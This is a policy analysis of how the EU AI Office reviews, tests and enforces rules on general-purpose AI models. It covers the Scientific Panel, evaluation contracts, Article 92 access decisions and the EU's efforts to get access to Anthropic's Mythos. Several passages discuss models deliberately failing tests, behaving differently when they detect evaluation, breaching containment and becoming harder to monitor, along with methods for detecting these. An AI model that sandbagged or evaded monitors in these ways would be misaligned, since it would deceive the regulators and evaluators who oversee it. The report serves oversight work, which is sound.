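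The third reply is that writing a report can discipline the company, even if nobody at the Office reads it closely. Staff who must name a threshold and explain the safety margin may discover that their colleagues disagree about both. In a 2025 pilot, Anthropic revised its sabotage risk report several times while METR was reviewing it, and METR revised its review as well (METR, 2025). Stelling and colleagues consider the published frameworks better suited to improving a company's own risk management than to holding it to account.

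That last judgement is a reason to require reports, but not to trust them. The discipline works best in a company that wants to find its mistakes. A company that mainly wants to release its model can treat the report as a writing exercise, and the Office would need independent evidence to tell which kind of company it was dealing with.

### Open standards

A reviewer who finds a weakness still has to decide whether it breaches the Code. For model evaluations, the Code requires at least the "state of the art", which it defines as the forefront of research, governance and technology that goes beyond best practice. Best practice is what providers of systemic-risk models accept among themselves. So a company can't defend an old test merely by showing that its competitors use it.

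It is less clear who decides where the forefront is. Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* that neither the Act nor the Code explains how to choose between competing claims. They want researchers, civil society and independent experts to help set the standard. A method would qualify if companies could feasibly adopt it, its benefits justified its burden and outsiders could check the claims made for it. The AI Office would assess methods, with support from the Scientific Panel where necessary.

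The Future Society, a non-profit that worked on the proposal, recommends that the Office keep a register of state-of-the-art methods, with restricted access to sensitive details. Reviewers would then not have to argue the same point with every provider. The Office would also have to keep the register up to date, because an outdated one could protect companies that use outdated tests.

Others want more guidance too. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) criticises the Code for giving companies too little practical help in turning its requirements into a working system. A statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu calls for regular reviews of the safety chapter, for instance every two years, with continuing advice from the Office between reviews.

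Leaving the standard open makes sense because a fixed list of tests would soon be out of date, and companies could train their models to pass it. Campos praised the Code for tying its detailed measures to the broader goal of keeping risk acceptable, which makes it harder for a company to satisfy a measure while defeating its purpose. But an open standard also requires the Office to have reviewers who know the latest research and can defend their judgement to a company that knows that research better.

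Whether a risk is "acceptable" is even harder to judge, because research cannot settle it. Suppose one provider tolerates a 1% yearly chance that its model contributes to a major attack, and another tolerates 0.1%. Both could explain their reasoning carefully and follow every procedure in the Code. The Office would still have to decide whether 1% is too high, and the Code gives no figure. It refers to the precautionary principle, which favours the stricter limit when the evidence is poor, but does not specify how much stricter the limit should be.

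If companies gave numbers, reviewers could at least see the disagreement. Campos hoped that companies would give governments rough probability ranges, such as a 1% to 10% chance that someone uses a model to kill more than a thousand people. A reviewer who receives only the word "moderate" should ask what range the company means by it.

### Signatories and the Taskforce

The European Commission focuses its enforcement on whether signatories keep to the Code, and it promises them more legal certainty and trust than it offers companies that prove compliance in other ways.

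The extra trust makes sense for routine matters, such as the form of a signatory's documents. Extending it to the results would be a mistake, because a company can follow the Code's procedure and still run a poor test. Reviewers who focus on the Code also still have to make difficult judgements, since they can't tell whether a signatory has kept to it without deciding what counts as state of the art.

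The Office chairs the Signatory Taskforce, where it and the signatories discuss what the Code requires so that companies apply it consistently. The Taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, dealt partly with "marginal-risk" clauses, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. A company with such a clause can change its approach to safety if competitors release increasingly capable models that may be unsafe.

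A company can reasonably argue for such a clause, because withholding one more model may protect few people if a dangerous ability is already available elsewhere. But Stelling and colleagues warn that several companies could each point to the others and lower their standards together. At the meeting, the Office told signatories to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

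The Office could raise the issue there and give all the signatories the same advice before a particular release depended on it. A reviewer who later finds a marginal-risk clause in a Framework can hold the company to that advice. However, "exceptional" and "appropriate" are also open to interpretation, and the reviewer will have to decide whether a competitor's latest model is reason enough to use the clause.

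The Taskforce also brings the regulator together with the companies it supervises. The companies know better than anyone which tests are practical, but they have an interest in keeping the requirements modest. Independent researchers could counter this by proposing stricter methods, if the Office gave them a regular way to do so. The Future Society recommends secure channels through which any expert could submit evidence, so that the Office does not rely only on the companies to learn what is feasible.

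## Getting outside expertise: the Scientific Panel and contractors

A thorough desk review may need a virologist, a hacker, a statistician and someone who has seen evaluations fail. The AI Office can't keep enough of each on its staff, so the law lets it draw on a panel of scientists, experts appointed for a single evaluation, and contractors. It also has its own scientific adviser. But secrecy rules restrict what outsiders may read, so they can more easily help the Office improve its questions and tests than help it read what developers submit.

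### Who sits on the Scientific Panel

Article 68 of the AI Act establishes the Scientific Panel. Marcelin says its purpose is to centralise expertise for the AI Office and for national authorities that ask for help. The Panel can warn the Office of systemic risks, advise on which models to classify as systemic-risk, and help develop evaluation methods. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the detailed rules and caps the Panel at 60 members.

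The Commission opened applications for the Scientific Panel on 16 June 2025 and announced the members on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission would rely on the Panel's alerts to monitor models during the year before the Commission's enforcement powers began, but for the first ten months of that year there was no Panel to send them. The Panel held its first meeting shortly before the powers took effect.

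The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) required candidates to have a PhD or equivalent experience, and expertise in at least one of eight areas. These include model evaluation, safeguards, cyber offence, providers' own security and the measurement of training compute. They also include biological weapons and loss of control, which matters because the Office's technical staff are strongest in cybersecurity.

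At least four-fifths of the Panel's members must be nationals of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. Each EU member state and each of the other three countries should have at least one member, if it has a suitable applicant, and none may have more than three. The list published by the European Commission includes nationals of all 27 member states. Eleven members, one short of the maximum, come from outside the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, and they include Americans, Canadians and Britons. The Office's citizenship rule would bar most such people from staff jobs, so the Panel gives it access to experts it could not hire.

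The panel's quotas apply to members' nationalities, not their employers. The chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh (Irish), Lorenzo Pacchiardi (Italian) and José Hernández-Orallo (Spanish) all belong to the same research centre at the University of Cambridge, and two other members used to. Most of the panel's 60 members are academics. Two members, Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald, helped write the Code of Practice, so the Office can ask them what they intended by a disputed measure.

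### Pay, time and national authorities

The Commission pays Panel members only when they serve as rapporteur (the person who leads a task) or contributor on a task the AI Office requested. It can also refund travel costs. A member who prepares a warning on their own initiative therefore seems to do so unpaid, even though warnings are the Panel's strongest power.

The rules do not set how many days members of the Scientific Panel must work. The European Commission expects members to attend meetings regularly, comment on documents and put the "necessary effort" into the tasks they accept. If each of the 60 members gave ten days a year, the Panel would supply 600 days, as much as six full-time reviewers who each spend 100 days a year on reviews. A task normally has one rapporteur and two contributors. If each of them spent five days on it, the 600 days would be enough for 40 tasks a year.

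The AI Office would not get all 40, because national authorities can also ask for the Panel's help. The Office has two weeks to decide whether a request is necessary and proportionate, taking into account the Panel's capacity and the need to give every member state access. If each of the 27 states made one successful request a year, they would use 405 of the 600 days. The Office can protect its own share by refusing requests, but it needs those governments' cooperation elsewhere.

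The Panel's early work suggests that it is good at helping the Office decide what to ask developers. On 9 October 2026 it held a special meeting on incidents in which companies lost control of their models, how well humans can monitor models, and AI systems that improve themselves. Members then contributed questions to the Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Office asked both companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, as Uuk noted.

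Writing questions is a good use of busy academics' time, because an expert can write a sharp one in an afternoon without seeing confidential documents. Longer projects have been slower to start. When the panel's members first met in person, on 23 November, the Commission's enforcement powers had been in force for almost four months, and the members were still working out the scope of their initial work on evaluations and on each of the main risks.

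### How a qualified alert works

Under Article 90 of the Act, the Panel can send the Office a qualified alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model meets the conditions for classification as a systemic-risk model. Suppose a member finds in July 2027 that the model made by Halden, the invented company, can break into business networks through its new browser controls. The procedure would run as follows:

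1. The member starts preparing an alert, which needs nobody's permission. If at least three members want to question outside experts, the chair can ask for a hearing. The Commission publishes a hearing's conclusions, so the members might avoid one if they did not want to advertise the weakness.
2. The members write the alert. It must name a contact point at Halden and set out the facts and the reasons for concern.
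3. The Panel votes. A simple majority of its members must agree, which means 31 if all 60 seats are filled.
4. The Panel sends the alert through a secure interface, where it can later correct or withdraw it.
5. The Office has two weeks to process the alert. If it asks for more information, the two weeks start only when it has the answer.
6. The Office decides whether to demand information from Halden, evaluate the model or request changes to it. It must inform the AI Board before it does any of these, and a rapporteur and two contributors from the Panel then advise the Commission. If it decides to do nothing, it closes the alert.

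The Office must therefore consider an alert, but it does not have to act on one. The regulation requires the Office to give reasons when it turns down a national authority's request for help or the Panel's request for documents, but not when it closes an alert. The Panel would have more influence if the Office had to explain in writing why it disagreed with 31 experts.

The European Commission justifies the majority vote by the possible consequences for the provider. The vote also protects the provider from one expert with a fixed idea. But collecting 31 votes from people with other jobs could take longer than the Office's two weeks. The Panel can speed up voting through its rules of procedure, which may allow a "silence procedure", in which a proposal normally passes unless members object by a deadline.

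The Commission reported no qualified alerts in its accounts of the October and November meetings. The Panel may still have sent one, because the publication rules cover its opinions and recommendations but do not expressly mention alerts. Since August 2026 the Office has been able to use its powers without waiting for an alert, as it did with OpenAI and Anthropic. An alert is now most useful when the Office has missed a problem or is reluctant to pursue it.

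### Can Panel members read Model Reports?

Panel members have no general right to read Model Reports. A rapporteur who needs confidential information can ask the AI Office to obtain it from the provider, but only if 20 members, a third of the Panel, authorise the request. The rapporteur must show that the task is impossible without the information and that the request goes no further than necessary.

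The Office then has two weeks to weigh the request against the need to protect the provider's trade secrets. If it agrees, the Commission can send the provider a formal request for information. Only the rapporteur and the contributors may read the reply, through a secure channel and for a limited time. The Office can still refuse them access if it foresees a security risk in how they plan to handle the material.

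This procedure covers documents that the Commission requests on the Panel's behalf. It gives members no way to obtain the Model Reports that the Office already has. The Office may be able to show a report to members whose advice it wants, but that would be its choice.

These limits also affect alerts. If only a rapporteur and two contributors have read the provider's documents, at least 28 of the 31 votes needed for an alert must come from members who haven't. Those members have to trust their colleagues or rely on public evidence. The Commission appoints the rapporteur after consulting the chair, so a member who starts an alert may not get the role, and the Office can influence who gets to ask for the evidence.

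There are good reasons to limit access strictly, since 60 people spread across universities and research groups are hard to protect from hackers, and a leaked report could explain how to defeat a model's safeguards. But the Office would probably gain more from three biologists with standing access to the relevant chapters than from 60 experts without it.

### The Lead Scientific Adviser

Alessandro Abate, the Lead Scientific Adviser, works for the Office itself, so the Panel's rules on documents need not restrict him. The European Commission says he supports the Office's scientific work on general-purpose models, including testing and evaluation, as well as innovation and adoption. The post was vacant for about two years, during which the Office helped shape the Code and received its first risk documents.

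Abate earned his doctorate at Berkeley in 2007 and worked at Stanford, the research institute SRI International and TU Delft before Oxford, the European Commission said when it appointed him. He specialises partly in verification, which means showing rigorously that a system stays within set limits. That is good training for judging whether a safety case's conclusion follows from its evidence, but less useful for deciding whether a virology test was hard enough.

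One adviser can't make up for a shortage of reviewers. If the Office received 60 Model Reports a year, he would have to read more than one a week on top of his other work. He can be more useful in disputes, for example by judging whether a provider has really answered an evaluator's objection.

The Commission's list of Panel members, last updated on 5 November 2026, still included Abate. If he holds both positions, he can vote on whether to send an alert to the Office he advises. The Panel exists partly to tell the Office what it has overlooked, so it would be better for him to abstain, even though one vote in 60 will rarely decide the outcome and the independence rules concern ties to AI providers, not to the Office.

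### Experts for a single evaluation

The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model under Article 92. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted less than two weeks before enforcement began, gives it three ways to find them. It can publish a call and build a standing list, from which it may later choose people without another selection procedure. It can also appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly, or buy the work through ordinary public procurement.

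Appointing Panel members as evaluators is probably the quickest option, since the Commission has already checked their qualifications and interests. But a member who evaluates a model may no longer be able to do a current Panel task impartially, and another member then has to take over that task. The Office therefore can't count on all 60 members for both evaluations and Panel work.

To judge whether an expert is independent, the Commission must consider:

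- shared ownership, management, staff or resources;
- contracts with the provider concerned, or with any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months;
- earlier appointments to carry out evaluations for the Commission.

The Commission has to weigh these ties, but none automatically disqualifies an expert. Someone who gave a paid one-day workshop at Google nine months ago could still evaluate a Mistral model. Ties to rivals count because a company's contractor may have reasons to be harsh on that company's competitors. The last item is more surprising because it may make an evaluator who has done good work for the Commission look less independent the next time. The aim may be to avoid experts who depend on the Commission's fees, but so few evaluators are available that a strict reading would soon empty the standing list.

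Experts must also keep business secrets confidential and maintain proper security throughout their appointment. The Commission must assess their security arrangements before appointing them. This favours established organisations over a lone academic, unless someone provides the academic with a secure place to work.

A provider can object to an expert by sending "reasoned observations". The Commission may end the appointment if these "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert does not meet the criteria. That is a high standard, so a provider can't easily remove an evaluator just for being tough. The regulation does not require the Commission to pause the evaluation while it considers the objection, but the provider may raise the same complaint in court if the evaluation leads to a fine.

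### The technical-assistance contracts

The Office has also bought outside help through a €9.08 million tender, divided into six lots, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. The money comes from the Digital Europe Programme, and bids were due by 25 August 2025, as BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025) reported. The forum post *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* gives the value of four lots:

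- €2 million for cyber offence;
- €1.8 million for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks;
- €1.8 million for loss of control;
- €1.2 million for harmful manipulation.

That leaves €2.28 million for the other two. One covers sociotechnical risks, which arise from how people and institutions use AI. The other pays for software, cloud infrastructure and methods for testing AI agents.

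The tender notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, lists similar work for each of the five risks. The contractors hold workshops with the Office to develop risk scenarios and thresholds. They build evaluation tools that are private to the Commission, and they fit existing public tests into the same framework. They also write a reporting template, brief the Office on new developments and carry out complex evaluations on request. These can include uplift studies, which measure how much better people do a dangerous task with a model's help than without it.

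Having its own scenarios and thresholds helps the Office address two weaknesses of desk review. Its reviewers can compare them with a provider's to see which attackers the provider left out and whether its limits are unusually loose. Private tests also help because a company can't train its model to pass a test it has never seen.

FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, leads the consortium for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Its announcement, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), names SecureBio and SaferAI as partners, with GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp as subcontractors. The work lasts three years. FAR.AI is also a subcontractor for the work on harmful manipulation, where it will try to make models misbehave.

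A consultancy that helped the Office prepare the Code has the contract for sociotechnical risks, according to Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026). Its partners include the Dutch research organisation TNO and academics from Leiden and Oxford. The work started in January 2026 and will continue until the end of 2028.

These two contracts had been running for less than a year by December 2026. Outsiders can't easily judge how much the contractors have delivered, because the most important products are deliberately kept private. The Panel's November discussions suggest that the Office was still developing its approach to evaluations.

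The €9.08 million budget is modest. Over three years it comes to about €3 million a year, enough for 30 people at the €101,000 the Commission budgets for a contract post. Consultants usually cost more, and some of the money must go on software and computing. Six organisations share the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear lot, which provides €600,000 a year, enough for six people at the same rate. The tasks in the notice do not include reading Model Reports, so the contracts give the Office's reviewers better tools but may not provide more people to do the reviewing.

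### Other institutions

Besides ENISA's help with cyber offence, the Office has support from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service. The Centre and the Office jointly run the Scientific Panel's secretariat, which checks for conflicts of interest and processes requests from national authorities. Sharing these tasks should save the Office some administrative work.

The Office also set up an Expert Forum on Frontier AI, which first met in April 2026. The European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness* (2026) presents the views of more than 100 experts on how Europe can compete in advanced AI. The experts may be useful contacts, but the report is about industrial strategy and does not help anyone judge a safety case.

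Foreign institutes could help more. The UK's AI Security Institute has tested some models that the Office supervises, and its results would let a reviewer check a provider's claims without repeating the tests. In autumn 2026, Commissioner Virkkunen called for closer cooperation among national AI safety organisations, according to Uuk. Developers give the British institute access voluntarily, so sharing confidential results would probably require the developers' consent or a new agreement between governments.

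### Experts with ties to the companies

The people who know the most advanced models best usually work for the companies that build them, or did so recently. Someone who left a leading developer five years ago left before ChatGPT came out. A rule that excluded anyone who had worked at a leading developer more recently would give the Office independent experts, but none who had worked on a model like the ones under review.

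The rules for the Scientific Panel avoid this by mainly restricting current ties to providers. Members may not work for a provider, or have a contract with one, from the time they apply until their term ends. Past jobs do not exclude them, and both Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton used to work at OpenAI. Members declare their jobs, consultancies and research funding from the past five years, along with current investments and relevant interests of close relatives. The Commission publishes these declarations.

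Under the 2025 regulation, the ban on current contracts covers only those that could affect a member's independence, since a literal reading would exclude anyone who pays for a chatbot. The Commission therefore has to decide whether, for instance, free computing credits from a developer could affect independence. The declaration form covers such support, including support for the expert's university department.

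Some ties to developers don't involve a contract or money. Marius Hobbhahn, a Panel member, co-founded the evaluation company Apollo. After Apollo's rushed test of Claude Sonnet 4.5, he probably knows well how a short deadline affects an evaluation, which is useful in a reviewer. But organisations that test models before release, as Apollo does, have a reason to stay on good terms with developers, because they need to be invited back.

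The same few names keep appearing. Adam Gleave, another Panel member, co-founded FAR.AI, the Office's lead contractor on biological and chemical risks. SecureBio already had a contract with the US government for similar evaluations (SecureBio, 2026), and OpenAI has used its virology test. SaferAI, which helped write G42's framework, also has a British government contract. Officials awarded it without competition "for technical reasons", according to Find a Tender, the UK's procurement website.

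None of this breaks the Panel's independence rules, which concern members' own ties to providers. But it means that the Office is sharing its specialists with other governments and with the industry it supervises, and that the people who check a method may know its designers. If the Panel has to give an opinion on a test that FAR.AI built, Gleave should take no part.

Banning current ties, publishing past ones and choosing experts separately for each task is probably the best approach available. It depends on the secretariat reading the declarations closely and sometimes turning down the best-qualified person. The three-person teams help, because the Commission can combine a rapporteur who has worked at a leading developer with two contributors who never have. In the narrowest fields, such as testing what information a model can give about making pathogens, the Commission may struggle to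 find three suitable people.

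## Testing a model when the report is not enough

A reviewer can't settle every doubt about a Model Report by asking for more documents. Even if Halden, the invented company, sent the complete record of its model's 20 failed cyber tasks, the AI Office wouldn't know whether the model would fail other tasks or had failed these on purpose. Somebody other than Halden has to test the model to find out.

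### When the Office may test

Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate any general-purpose model to check whether its provider complies with the Act, but only if the answers to a formal request for information are insufficient. The Office can also evaluate a systemic-risk model to investigate systemic risks at EU level, without requesting information first. The law lists a qualified alert from the Scientific Panel as a particular reason to investigate, but the Office can start without one.

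For a model like Halden's, the systemic-risk ground looks easier to defend in court. Article 92 does not define "insufficient", so a provider that has answered every question honestly could argue that the Office already has what it needs. That argument is much weaker if the Office is investigating a risk rather than the provider's compliance.

In both cases the Office must consult the AI Board but doesn't need its consent. Before requesting access, the Office may also hold a structured dialogue with the provider about internal testing, safeguards and other measures against systemic risk. This can save a lot of work. For example, Halden might mention that it keeps a version of the model that never refuses, and the Office would then know to ask for that version.

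However, Article 92 sets no time limit for the dialogue, and people keep using the model while it continues. Lawfare warned before enforcement began that if the dialogues produced only vague assurances, providers would conclude that the Office was reluctant to confront them. The dialogue is optional, and the Office should probably skip it when a provider has already been slow to answer.

### The access decision

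A request for access must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, the deadline, and the fines for refusing. Article 2 of Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, which the European Commission adopted in July 2026, adds the practical details. The regulation entered into force on 10 August, eight days after the powers themselves took effect, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

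The Commission must specify in its decision the technical means of access, the components it wants and the conditions. There is no standard deadline, so the Commission sets one each time. It can also set minimum technical requirements, including how quickly the model responds and how much work it can process at once.

These requirements can determine whether a test is feasible. Suppose the Office wants to give Halden's model 300 new cyber tasks. If the model failed them all, that would be about enough to bring the upper bound on its success rate below 1%. Each attempt uses five million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. One attempt at each task would take 104 days through an interface that handles 10,000 tokens a minute, and 25 hours through one that handles a million.

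The provider must also ensure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes an appropriate evaluation. For example, an evaluator of biological risks has to keep asking how to make a pathogen, which might normally lead the provider to close a customer's account.

The Commission can require the provider to switch off any logging of the Commission's use of the model, as far as needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. Otherwise the provider could read the test questions in its logs and train its next model on them. It could also recognise the evaluators' account and give them a more cautious version of the model. But without logs, the provider may not notice if someone steals the evaluators' login, and it has less evidence if it disputes the results. The Office would need to keep good records of its own.

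### What each kind of access can reveal

The access must be appropriate to the evaluation's aim. The regulation lists several kinds of access, and the Commission may ask for every level that the provider's employees have. The regulation doesn't explain what each kind is for, but the technical differences between them suggest the following uses.

| Access to | What evaluators can do | What they may learn that a Model Report can't tell them |
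|---|---|---|
| Programming interface | Give the model new tasks through software | Whether the provider's scores hold up on tests it has never seen |
| Internal versions and tools | Use what employees use, such as a version that doesn't refuse | What the model can do without its safeguards |
| Source code | Read the programs around the model | Whether the filters and the scoring software work as the provider described |
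| Weights (the model's parameters) | Train the model further and examine its internal activity | Whether the model has abilities that ordinary prompting didn't bring out |
| Hosting infrastructure | Inspect the servers and their security | Whether an intruder could copy the weights, and which version customers really get |
| System state | Inspect and change what the model is working with in the middle of a task | Whether it behaves differently once signs of a test disappear |

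Evaluators could resolve most doubts about Halden's cyber result with only the first two. With 300 new tasks, better tools and a version of the model that doesn't refuse, they could tell whether the 20 failures reflected its real ability.

Deliberate failure is harder to detect from outside. Evaluators who have the model's weights can train it briefly on a few correct solutions. If its scores on unrelated tasks then jump, it probably had the ability already, since a few examples are unlikely to teach it a new skill. Evaluators can also look for patterns of internal activity that appear when the model processes a prompt as a likely test. Neither method is conclusive, and a clean result wouldn't rule out hidden abilities.

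Access to the weights is also the most dangerous kind, because a thief who copied them would have the model permanently, without the filters on Halden's servers. Evaluators can reduce the risk by working on the company's machines instead of taking a copy. A provider that wants to withhold the weights will probably argue that the programming interface is enough for the test, and the Office will need people who understand the test well enough to explain why it isn't.

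### What a test needs

Testing takes staff away from reading reports. If two engineers and a security specialist each spend 20 working days on a cyber evaluation, it takes 60 days of staff time. Ten such evaluations a year would take 600 of the 2,500 days that 25 members of the AI Safety unit could spend on review. The Office can appoint outside experts instead, but according to Lawfare, the pool of qualified evaluators is even thinner than the Office's own team.

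The Office needs little computing power of its own when a model runs on the provider's servers, although Article 2 doesn't settle who pays for the use. It needs much more to run a large model itself. Moonshot's Kimi K3, whose weights are open, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Next Web. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone would fill the memory of 20 chips with 141 gigabytes each, and processing text would take more. The Office can rent such machines, and one of its technical-assistance contracts covers cloud infrastructure. It can start testing an open model like this one as soon as the weights are published, without an access decision.

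Testing a closed model requires a more secure setting. EU bodies have some suitable infrastructure. Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *EU Agencies Test Chinese Open-Weight AI Models* that agencies were evaluating Chinese models on secure systems, apparently with the aim of running them locally. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the Joint Research Centre are also due to have a secure testing platform ready by the end of 2026.

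The AI Office can't count on that platform, though. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reserves it mainly for testing how well AI helps to defend networks. Participants bring their own model access and tools and pay their own costs. The Commission says that evaluating models for the AI Act "requires different skills and resources".

The Office relies partly on its contractors for test sets, and they are building private ones that will quickly become outdated. The Action Plan cites research by the UK's AI Security Institute in which the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete without help has been doubling in months rather than years. Tasks that no model can complete today may be so easy for next year's models that they no longer show which models are more capable.

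The Commission admits that most of the leading organisations that test models before release are from outside the EU. It plans to support an EU evaluation capacity in 2027, which must cover cybersecurity. Providers could use it as their outside evaluator under the Code of Practice, and the Office would then receive its findings with the Model Report. But if providers pay for that work, the Commission would have to consider those contracts before appointing the same evaluators under Article 92.

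The Office is also considering "embedded evaluations" of systemic-risk models, and the European Commission's *Call for participants* asks experts for advice on them. The term presumably means that evaluators work inside the provider's company. This would reduce the need for secure facilities in Brussels but make the evaluators depend more on the provider's staff.

Lack of time may be the Office's biggest obstacle. Suppose a reviewer finishes Halden's April report on 3 May 2027 and requests more records, which arrive on 24 May and prove insufficient. The Office consults the Board and issues an access decision on 14 June, and Halden provides access on 28 June. Twenty working days of tests end on 23 July. Halden released its browser upgrade on 6 July, so the results apply to a version many customers no longer use. The Office could save the three weeks spent waiting for records by relying on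 the systemic-risk ground from the start, and it should try to include planned upgrades in its access decision.

### How the EU sought access to Mythos

Before August 2026, the Commission could only ask for access to a model. Its negotiations with Anthropic that year are the best evidence of how well such requests work.

Anthropic announced Mythos in April and warned of its ability to find and exploit security flaws. It gave selected organisations a preview through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software before others had such a tool. The programme grew to roughly 200 organisations, including the US government, according to *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026). *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (CEPS, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested the preview early and found that it completed expert-level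 cyber tasks more than 70% of the time.

The Commission first said that Anthropic already had duties towards Europe. In April its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the company had committed to the Code, which requires it to deal with risks from a service "that may or may not be offered in Europe", according to Mobile World Live's *Anthropic talks AI models with European Commission* (2026). But a company's duty to assess risks does not give the regulator access to its model.

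In May, OpenAI offered the Commission access to its cyber model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* contrasted this offer with weeks of unsuccessful requests for Anthropic's Mythos. Blockport's *EU in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over model access* reported that Anthropic had met EU officials four or five times without offering access.

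Thirty members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to Commissioner Virkkunen in May, calling for ENISA to get access and warning that EU cybersecurity rules were not ready for the new hacking tools, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. The Parliament's internal market committee also invited Anthropic to a public hearing, but the company declined, saying the invitation had come at short notice. The Commission responded that in August it would ensure access "if needed", in a statement quoted in IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

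At the end of May, after Commission officials had travelled to San Francisco, Anthropic offered to let ENISA join Project Glasswing. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that ENISA would be the first EU body to join. ENISA still couldn't use the model. The EU first had to set up an access mechanism with suitable safeguards, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*, and the two sides had to agree on terms.

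The US government then restricted Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on 12 June, according to *Fable 5 & Mythos 5 Europe's Wake Up Call* by the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, a French advisory council. The order barred foreign nationals from the models, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, and the company disabled both models worldwide. Constantin reported that some early testers, such as the American firms Dragos and Cisco, kept the preview, but that ENISA did not. In the council's view, the order made real the threat of a "kill switch", which people had often discussed in the preceding months.

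The US government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Fable 5 became available to the public again, but Anthropic at first offered Mythos 5 only to approved American organisations, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. On 10 September, five months after the announcement, the Commission confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it. ENISA received OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September.

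Even then, ENISA was given Mythos 5 for defensive use only, and it did not receive the newer version, 5.1. According to Techzine's source, the British institute did not get 5.1 either, so the restriction was not aimed at the EU. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission has disclosed which configuration ENISA is testing, so the results would be hard for outsiders to interpret.

### Would the new powers have helped?

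Anthropic had good reason to be cautious, because each additional organisation with access to a powerful hacking tool adds to the risk that someone will steal or misuse it, and the EU had no secure arrangement ready. The company declined to comment when ENISA's access began, so its view of the later delay is not public. The Commission called the talks constructive but complained in its Action Plan that providers often don't explain how they choose who gets access.

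An access decision under Article 92 would have set a deadline for the talks, and it could have gone further than the eventual agreement. A rule limiting evaluators to defensive uses would probably count as a constraint that materially impedes a test of cyber offence. The Commission could also have asked for access for the AI Office itself, whereas the September announcement mentioned only ENISA.

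It is less certain that Article 92 covered Mythos, because Anthropic never released it generally. Techzine describes Fable 5 as the same model with more restrictions. If that is right and Anthropic offered Fable 5 in the EU, the Commission could argue that it was entitled to test Mythos too.

The powers would not have overridden the US order. A company facing an American ban and a conflicting European demand has to disobey one of them, and Anthropic's staff and servers are mostly under US jurisdiction. But the order can't explain the whole delay. It lasted 18 of the 101 days between Bloomberg's report and the September announcement, although Anthropic kept Mythos 5 to American organisations for some time afterwards. Nobody has published a breakdown of what caused the rest of the delay. If the missing security arrangements caused much of it, the EU could have shortened the wait by preparing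 them earlier.

### The blueprint for structured access

The Commission promised in July to write a European blueprint for structured access, in which a provider gives selected users access under agreed conditions. It is due to finish the blueprint with ENISA by the end of 2026. The blueprint will suggest criteria for choosing organisations, including public authorities and operators of critical infrastructure, and security rules for those that get access. It should also encourage providers to tell the EU early about planned access programmes.

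The blueprint would address some of what went wrong with Mythos. It should include a plan for when a provider or a foreign government withdraws access, and the Commission will explore buying access jointly with member states. But it is guidance and creates no new duties for providers. And because its purpose is to help Europeans defend their networks, a provider could follow it fully without giving the AI Office what it needs to check a Model Report.

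Kroet wrote in July that Brussels was "reduced to negotiating access with the US". Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, argued that Europe depends more on foreign infrastructure than on foreign models. For testing, the infrastructure problem is the easier one to fix, because the Office needs only enough computers to run a model, not to train one.

### Evaluations so far

By early December 2026, no one had publicly reported that the Commission had opened or completed an Article 92 evaluation. On 6 December, the Commission was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies to its questions about that summer's agent incidents, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Article 92 doesn't require the Commission to announce an evaluation, so one could be under way.

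The Next Web presented ENISA's work on Mythos 5 and Astra as an early example of the AI Act in operation. The work is useful practice, and ENISA may pass on what it learns. But the Commission obtained access by agreement, and a provider that dislikes the tests can still withdraw.

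## Demanding information and opening a case

Providers can't lawfully ignore a formal demand from the Commission, though they can pull out of a voluntary test. Besides testing models, the Commission can use the AI Act to demand information from providers of general-purpose models (Article 91), require them to change or withdraw a model (Article 93) and fine them (Article 101). Lawyers in the Regulation and Compliance unit presumably do much of this work, but they need evaluators to tell them whether a company's answer makes technical sense.

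### Requests for information

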